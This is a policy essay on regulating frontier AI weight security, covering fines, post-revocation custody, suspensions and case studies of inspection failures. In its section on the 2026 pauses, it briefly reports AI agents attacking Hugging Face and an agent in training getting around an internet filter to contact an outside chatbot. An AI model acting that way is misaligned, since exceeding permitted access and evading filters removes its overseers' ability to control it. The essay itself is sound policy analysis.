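A cap of, for example, 2% of annual revenue would limit total fines. For repeated or severe violations, the regulator could also stop a developer from training or deploying frontier models until it fixed the critical problems.

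The 30-day deadline is reasonable for rebuilding a server room but far too long to leave weights exposed, since a thief can copy a large model in hours. The plan should therefore also set a much shorter deadline for temporary protections, such as closing an outside connection the same day.

RAND's proposed fines are much larger than those in state law. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. From January 2027, New York can impose up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for later ones. The EU AI Act allows the largest fines, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

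In August 2026, Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. A company with that revenue earns California's maximum fine in about eight minutes and RAND's $10 million in less than an hour and a half. RAND's 2% cap would be $1.3 billion, but a company paying $5 million a day would take more than eight months to reach it. The EU maximum would be about $1.95 billion, though it is lower for a fast-growing company because the Act uses the previous financial year's turnover.

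The state fines are too small to affect the largest developers' decisions about security spending. A developer that needed $50 million to isolate its servers could pay California's maximum fine 50 times for the same money. RAND's cap of 2% of annual revenue reduces the fines for smaller companies. If a company's revenue is below $500 million, the cap is lower than the $10 million starting fine, so a badly negligent small developer would pay less than the scale suggests, even though it could lose a model as dangerous as a larger developer's.

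SAFE-AI would also publish the names of developers that fail to comply, possibly with the nature of the violation. This could embarrass a company more than a fine would, but describing the violation would also show thieves where the company's security is weak. The regulator should publish the details only after the developer has fixed the weakness.

### The weights after a revocation

A holder that loses its approval still has the weights. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic disabled both models for its customers but kept the weights. If a regulator revoked an approval because of poor security, the weights would remain under that same poor security.

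An appeal could prolong the risk of theft. Suppose a badly secured model has a 1% chance of being stolen each month. Over an 18-month appeal, the chance of theft would be about 17% (1 − 0.99^18). If the holder had to fix the worst weakness within a week, the chance of theft before the fix would be about 0.2%.

US gun law is a poor model here. If a dealer asks, ATF must postpone a license revocation while the dealer challenges it at a hearing, and the dealer can then go to court. A dealer who loses can usually sell the remaining stock to another dealer. If the business closes for good, its records go to ATF within 30 days. This system treats the stock mainly as property to sell, which works for guns because the dealer no longer has them after the sale, but a company that sells model weights can keep a copy.

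Rules for radioactive material are a better model. An NRC licence continues to cover possession of the material after its expiry date, until the NRC ends it in writing. During that time, the holder may use the material only for work related to closing down, must keep controlling access, and must account for where everything goes. Nuclear plants also keep their security duties after they stop producing power. Oyster Creek in New Jersey shut down in 2018, but the NRC (2022) ordered its owner to correct security violations and announced a $50,000 fine.

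The US rules on pathogens are even closer to what is needed for weights, because a laboratory's duty to secure its pathogens doesn't depend on permission to use them. A laboratory that loses its registration must immediately stop using the pathogens, secure them against theft and follow the government's instructions for disposal.

For weights, a regulator would have three main options:

| Order | Main advantage | Main weakness |
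|---|---|---|
| Secure the weights in place | The holder can resume work if it wins an appeal | The holder still controls the site |
| Transfer them to a more secure site | The weights leave a dangerous site | The holder may keep a copy, and the recipient gains a valuable model |
| Delete them | Listed copies no longer need protection | Nobody can undo it or prove that no other copy exists |

After a failed inspection, the regulator should normally order the holder to secure the weights at once. The holder could disconnect them from outside networks, encrypt them with a new key, delete the other copies and remove almost everyone's access. To stop the holder from using the weights secretly, the regulator could require two key shares and give one to an independent custodian, so that neither could decrypt the weights alone. The order would also have to cover copies held by cloud companies.

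Transferring the weights is risky because the holder still has to delete the original, and a competitor that received the weights could use them. The regulator should probably limit transfers to a neutral storage company, or to cases where the holder can no longer protect the weights itself.

Deletion is the only one of the three that a later court ruling can't reverse, so the regulator should wait until the appeal is over unless the holder agrees. There is some precedent for ordering deletion. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models developed with improperly obtained photos and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. For dangerous weights, an inspector should watch the deletion and check the register, storage logs and backups. Destroying the decryption key would also make any encrypted backups the inspector missed unusable,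 but it wouldn't affect a copy that someone had already decrypted.

The order to secure the weights must take effect before the appeal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists several orders that took effect immediately, although the companies had agreed to their terms. An AI regulator would need the same power when a holder objects, with a quick hearing afterwards. It would also need money for guards, storage and deletion, because a developer that has lost its approval may soon lose its customers too. The NRC requires some holders of radioactive material to set aside funds for closing their sites, and AI developers could do the same for securing and deleting weights.

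### Compelled suspension and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in 2026 without a regulator's order. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks, Axios reported. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

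OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools until it was confident in additional safeguards.

These pauses were probably quicker than any regulator's order could have been, because the companies already had the facts, could stop a run themselves and didn't need to hold a hearing. The pauses also make it harder for developers to argue that any suspension would ruin them, although a company that chooses when to pause can avoid the most expensive moments.

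Each company decided what to stop, when to restart and whether its repairs were good enough. Competition can also make a company less willing to pause. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A mandatory suspension would apply regardless of what competitors did.

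The 2026 pauses mainly concerned what AI agents might do during training and testing. Pausing that work could prevent another attack by an agent, but it wouldn't protect stored weights from a spy who already had access. A regulator that suspended a developer for poor custody would therefore also have to order it to secure the weights.

The regulator could still use a voluntary pause. The NRC often turns a company's promises into a binding "confirmatory order" and, in return, gives up a fine or a formal notice of violation. An AI regulator could do the same on the first day of a pause, recording what the developer had stopped and which repairs it had to finish before restarting. As at Peach Bottom, the developer would report when it was ready, and inspectors would check the repairs. After a serious lapse in custody, they could also require the developer to withstand a new simulated attack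 on a dummy file before it resumed work.

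## Evidence that inspection prevents loss, and the case against it

No published study seems to have measured whether inspections prevent the theft of anything like model weights. The best causal evidence comes from workplace safety, where inspections seem to prevent harm. But inspectors have visited nuclear and biological sites for years and missed serious failures, so the value of an inspection depends heavily on what inspectors check.

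### Random inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some companies in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these companies with 409 that the agency had not inspected, matching each pair by industry, region and number of employees.

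Random selection matters because inspectors often visit a company after a serious accident. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year anyway, so the visit can look effective even if it had no effect. The researchers also counted injuries from insurance claims instead of the companies' own safety logs. Inspectors often make a company keep better logs, which can make injuries appear to rise.

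The inspected companies had 9.4% fewer injuries than the others, and their injury costs were 26% lower. Levine (2012) told Congress there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales or jobs. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected companies had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

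The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in injuries runs from about 2% to more than 15%. A Department of Labor review rates the causal evidence as only "moderate", because the researchers didn't know which companies had been in the draw and had to choose the comparison group themselves.

The same researchers later studied a federal programme that used a true lottery to choose which of 13,251 especially hazardous workplaces to inspect. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. But about a quarter of the workplaces that weren't chosen were inspected within the next three years anyway, so the comparison probably understates the effect. The published version, Johnson, Levine and Toffel's *Improving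 Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The agency could have prevented up to twice as many by choosing workplaces better.

### How far injuries resemble theft

Some failures that lead to injuries resemble those that lead to theft. A missing guard on a saw and a former employee's password that still works both come from neglect, and an inspector who finds either can have it fixed the same day. Replacing the guard removes the hazard, but a thief who can't use the password will try another way in. Inspections may therefore do less to stop a determined spy than to prevent accidents.

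An employer also usually learns of an injury at once, whereas a developer may never learn of a theft. Even if every theft came to light, there would be too few to study. If inspections reduced thefts by 9.4%, as they did injuries, researchers would need about 1,700 thefts in the uninspected group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two equal groups of companies. There are only a dozen or so large developers, and nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights by December 2025. Regulators will have to rely on weaker evidence, such as cases in which inspected sites failed.

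### Nuclear weapons at Minot

On 30 August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber without noticing that they still carried nuclear warheads. The plane then flew them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Staff at Minot had changed which missiles to send, but the daily work documents still listed the original ones. Four groups, from the storage crew to the aircrew, should each have checked what the missiles carried, and none did so properly. A crew at Barksdale followed the procedure and found the warheads.

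Air Force inspectors had regularly examined all the steps that failed, including removal from storage, transport and loading. But according to the Defense Science Board's *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008), they had never questioned a major change in how crews kept custody. Crews had once signed for each weapon by serial number at every handover, but had stopped doing so for bomber weapons on the assumption that custody changed only when a weapon was due to leave the base.

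The board, which advises the Pentagon, described other shortcuts in its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008). Crews were supposed to spend about 45 minutes checking the storage building before doing anything else, but they had begun hooking up the trailer during the check. Missiles without warheads were once marked with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 Minot was using a single sheet of paper instead. The checklists told crews to "verify" what each missile carried, but some crews didn't think this required them to look.

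The inspectors needed no formal qualifications, and the Air Force had no training course for them. Their instructions were vague, and some readiness inspections covered the preparation of only one aircraft. The shortcuts had developed over more than a decade, so they probably looked normal by then. Someone inspecting an AI developer could make the same mistake by comparing its practices with those seen the year before instead of with the approved security plan.

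The incident did not immediately make the inspections stricter. From September 2007 to April 2008, 20 of 21 inspections ended in a "satisfactory" rating. A second team from another Pentagon agency took part in these inspections and considered five of the units unsatisfactory, but its opinion did not affect the ratings.

The Air Force amended its instructions to address the specific failures. The board also recommended bringing back signed handovers, storing live and dummy missiles separately, and having the second team assess the inspectors instead of the units. The board later recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units, as Kristensen reported in *Defense Science Board*. In a further review, it found "important improvements", including in how the Air Force inspects, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bottom Line*.

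### The break-in at Y-12

On 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee. They reached the building where the United States stores highly enriched uranium, defaced it and hammered on its wall, but did not get inside. Guards assumed the activists were maintenance workers. Y-12 had planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

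The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that a camera covering the site of the break-in had been broken for about six months. Another device had a broken feature that would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone. Staff had tested only whether the device sent a signal, and they did not know how long the feature had been broken.

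The site belonged to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), but contractors ran it. Federal officials sent headquarters favourable quarterly reports based on the contractors' self-assessments. According to a later report by the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, NNSA had confirmed that the main contractor's system for checking its own work met expectations.

A separate federal review in May 2012 found that Y-12's systems were very likely to detect an intruder. In July the alarms went off, but the cameras and guards failed. The review had covered only the alarms, not how they worked with the cameras and guards. Site officials also received a daily list of broken equipment but never worked out the faults' combined effect. Some believed they couldn't demand repairs as long as the contractor had listed the fault and arranged a substitute, such as sending a guard to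 look.

After the break-in, the site reclassified its cameras as critical equipment within 24 hours and began repairing them, but one of the repaired cameras broke again within days. NNSA also put the guards and the security equipment under one contractor. According to Oak Ridge Today's *Y-12 evaluation* (2013), the contractor had replaced important sensors, shortened repair times, improved its testing and greatly reduced false alarms.

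A developer could repeat this failure with a traffic meter that works perfectly but sends its alerts to an inbox that nobody reads.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

In May 2015, a commercial laboratory told the Pentagon that it had received live anthrax from the military. The shipment came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that irradiated anthrax to kill it so that other laboratories could use the spores safely. GAO reports that Dugway made 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015. According to the U.S. Army, the shipments went to all 50 states and nine foreign countries.

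The Federal Select Agent Program inspected laboratories that held live anthrax, but its security rules no longer covered a batch once staff declared the spores dead. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that the programme's reporting forms did not require laboratories to identify incidents in which staff had failed to kill a sample, so nobody knows how many there were across the country. The Pentagon also carried out its own inspections, but it did so irregularly and did not check whether old problems stayed fixed.

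The Pentagon's review found that most of the staff "appear to have followed their own protocols correctly" (Defense One, *You're Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now*, 2015), but the protocols were wrong. Staff cultured only 5% of each sample to check for live spores, the smallest share at any Defense Department laboratory (The Washington Times, 2015). If ten spores had survived in a sample, a test of 5% would miss all of them about 60% of the time. Staff also tested soon after irradiation, which may have made live spores harder to identify, according to Hassell's testimony for the Pentagon (2015). When officials retested 33 batches, 17 contained live anthrax.

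An inspector who compared the staff's work with the protocol would have had nothing to report. Finding the problem required questioning the protocol or independently testing a finished batch. The Pentagon later announced new procedures for killing and testing anthrax, along with a single office in charge and a standing safety review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD To Change Anthrax Testing, Inactivation*.

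An AI regime could have the same gap if a developer can take a model off the register by declaring it harmless. A compressed model might appear harmless only because the company's test for dangerous abilities was too short. Inspectors should have outside evaluators retest a sample of the models that leave the register.

### Iraq before 1991

Until the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq about twice a year to check the uranium fuel for its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and they accounted for all of it. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

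The inspectors missed it because their routine work covered only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never done so to find secret sites and had little intelligence about where to look.

The routine inspections may still have had some effect. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq planned to take the reactor fuel and quickly build a bomb from it, but all the fuel was still there when inspectors counted it again that November, and the war then ended the plan. For years before the invasion, Iraq had chosen to enrich its own uranium, which was much slower and more expensive than using the fuel that inspectors were counting.

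After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to sites throughout Iraq, and they uncovered the programme. In 1997, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement. States that join must declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples, which can contain traces of secret work.

A dishonest AI company could similarly keep a perfect register of the copies at one data centre while running unlisted copies at another. To find them, inspectors would need the right to visit sites that aren't on the register, and some evidence of where to look.

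### When chemical inspections stopped

In July 2023, the legal authority for the US chemical-security programme, CFATS, expired. CISA, the agency that ran it, could no longer require companies to declare their chemicals, enforce their security plans or inspect their plants. It also stopped checking plant workers' names against the government's terrorism records. CISA says its inspectors had found at least one security gap in more than a third of past inspections.

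Little is known about what happened to security at the plants afterwards, because the government lost its main way of finding out when the inspections ended. The plants kept their fences and cameras, and some companies probably carried on with their plans voluntarily. Others may have put off repairs or cancelled expensive improvements.

Counting attacks wouldn't show much about whether inspections prevent them. If three years passed without a terrorist attack on any of the plants, the true rate could still be as high as one a year, at 95% confidence. The programme existed to prevent attacks much rarer than that. The lapse also stopped inspections at every plant at once, which left no inspected group for comparison. Congress could have learned much more by ending inspections at a randomly chosen half of the plants, then sending inspectors to every plant two years later to count the security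 gaps.

Mitch and colleagues had the same problem when they compared US security programmes. They could not draw firm conclusions about which approach gave the best security, because little is public about how well the regulated organisations protected themselves. They could say more about compliance, which tended to suffer when a programme lacked legal authority, staff, clear requirements or penalties, although Dugway showed that an organisation can comply and still fail.

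### Objections to inspecting AI developers

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so an inspection regime that prevents nine thefts out of ten can still fail. Locks and encryption can fail in the same way, but they are still worth having. If inspections cut a developer's yearly chance of losing a model from 10% to 5%, the chance over three years would fall from 27% to 14%.

Delaying a theft also has some value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, if a theft were delayed by two years, others could by then train an equally capable model with an eighth of the compute. But delaying the theft of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be useful only if governments used the time to prepare.

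The inspection regime does not cover open-weight models. Guarding a closed model achieves little if anyone can download an open one that is just as dangerous. The regulator should therefore keep comparing closed models with the best open ones, and relax its custody rules for a closed model once an open one is as dangerous. Inspectors would then have more time for closed models that are more dangerous than any open one.

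Know-how is harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain a developer's methods. The specialists they consulted considered human routes, such as careless conversations and conference talks, highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. The main defence is to divide the information so that few people know all of it. An inspector could partly check this, for example by asking an engineer to try to open another team's files, but couldn't check what the engineer tells friends. The strictest levels of protection would restrict researchers' travel and communication, and would probably disrupt their work more than guarding weights does.

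This is a good reason not to promise too much, but inspecting weights still has some value. A thief who has only the methods still needs the chips, data and time to train a model. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them, so protecting the weights helps protect those methods.

Another objection is that AI security changes faster than official standards. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found DHS had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and that some companies no longer considered it relevant. Regulators could avoid this by writing only general rules, but the Air Force had trouble when it tried that in the early 1990s. It replaced detailed regulations with instructions that inspectors and crews found much less clear, which, according to the Defense Science Board, led to long disagreements about what the instructions required.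 A general law with a specific security plan for each company would reduce both problems, provided the regulator can approve changes to the plan within weeks. If approval takes a year, companies will either keep outdated controls or ignore the plan.

Inspections can also teach staff to satisfy inspectors instead of stopping thieves. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, a federal inspector at Y-12 after the break-in there found a copy of a guards' test in a patrol vehicle the day before the guards were due to take it. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reports that many of the guards and their supervisors had already received the questions and answers.

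The best reply is the California study, which counted injuries rather than violations and found fewer at the inspected companies. Practical tests also make rehearsed answers less useful. But the company still has to look for its own weaknesses. The Defense Science Board thought the system wasn't working if senior commanders learned about a unit's readiness mainly from inspectors, and the same applies to a developer's executives.

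The cost of security rules could keep small companies out of the market. Mitch and colleagues also warn that strict rules could slow American developers and help competitors in countries such as China. The required controls would cost far more than the inspections, especially at SL5. Quarterly visits would need roughly 43 inspectors. At $500,000 each per year, they would cost $21.5 million annually, or about $1.8 million for each of 12 developers.

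The California study offers little reassurance here, since its companies averaged 34 employees and were not in a global race. A better answer is to base the strictest controls on what a model can do, so that a small company with an ordinary model never faces them. The government could also pay part of the security costs of a small company whose model turns out to be dangerous. A successful theft would probably help foreign rivals more than a few months' delay at an American company would. But if the regulator demanded SL5 for models that didn't need it, the objection would be justified.

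Finally, inspectors give spies more people to recruit. If 500 employees already know how a developer protects its weights, a team of four inspectors increases that number by less than 1%. The inspectors also know less than most of those employees, provided they have no accounts on the systems and take no documents away.

### Approval without inspection

Approving a developer's security once makes sense if what was approved stays the same, but at Y-12 it did not. NNSA dropped a planned barrier around the uranium building before construction finished in 2008, so an approval based on the original plans would not have matched the site as built. A camera broke years later, and even a thorough check on opening day would not have caught that.

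Approvals that expire after a year would be better, because the developer would have to apply again. But officials who renewed them without a visit would be relying on self-attestation, which has a poor record among defence contractors. If they did visit, the visit would in effect be an inspection on a predictable date.

### Liability

Another option is to make developers pay for the harm that a thief does with their weights. Each company could then choose the cheapest way to prevent theft, and regulators would not need to understand its systems. An insurer might also require inspections before covering the company.

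Companies have too little incentive to prevent thefts that could cause very large harms. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of a theft that leads to $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion. If investigators could trace only one such theft in four back to the company, its expected loss would fall to $250 million, a fortieth of the expected damage. A court might also decide that the thief, not the company, was responsible.

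The California study suggests that inspection can prevent harm that liability doesn't, even when the harm is easy to trace. Employers there already paid for injuries through workers' compensation insurance, and random inspections still reduced the number of injuries. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a small company's premiums may depend only weakly on its own accidents. But the US also uses both liability and inspection for nuclear power, requiring plant owners to carry accident insurance and admit NRC inspectors.

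### Voluntary security with government help

The government could instead help developers protect themselves. Mitch and colleagues suggest sharing intelligence about attackers with developers, giving them more access to government penetration testers and staff-vetting programmes, and working with them on technical standards. Developers would have no new duties, and some of this help would be hard to get elsewhere, since a private company can't easily find out which foreign agency is trying to recruit its staff. But Mitch and colleagues expect this option to achieve the least security of the options they compared, and expect results to be uneven across the industry.

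The US electricity industry tried voluntary standards for decades. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people, power companies created a body to set reliability rules, but it could not force anyone to follow them and some companies didn't. The body itself asked for legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005, two years after the country's largest blackout.

Voluntary schemes are also hard to evaluate, because the best companies tend to join. The federal workplace-safety agency says that members of its voluntary programme have injury rates far below the average for their industries. As Levine pointed out, a company needs a below-average injury rate to join and to stay in, so the figures don't show that membership prevents injuries. Similarly, if only the most careful AI developers accepted government help, their good security wouldn't show that the scheme worked, and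 a thief could still steal from the other developers.

Government help would work better alongside inspections than in place of them. Inspectors could tell a developer which weakness to fix, and government testers could help fix it. Some help could start before Congress passes an inspection law, because developers can accept it voluntarily.
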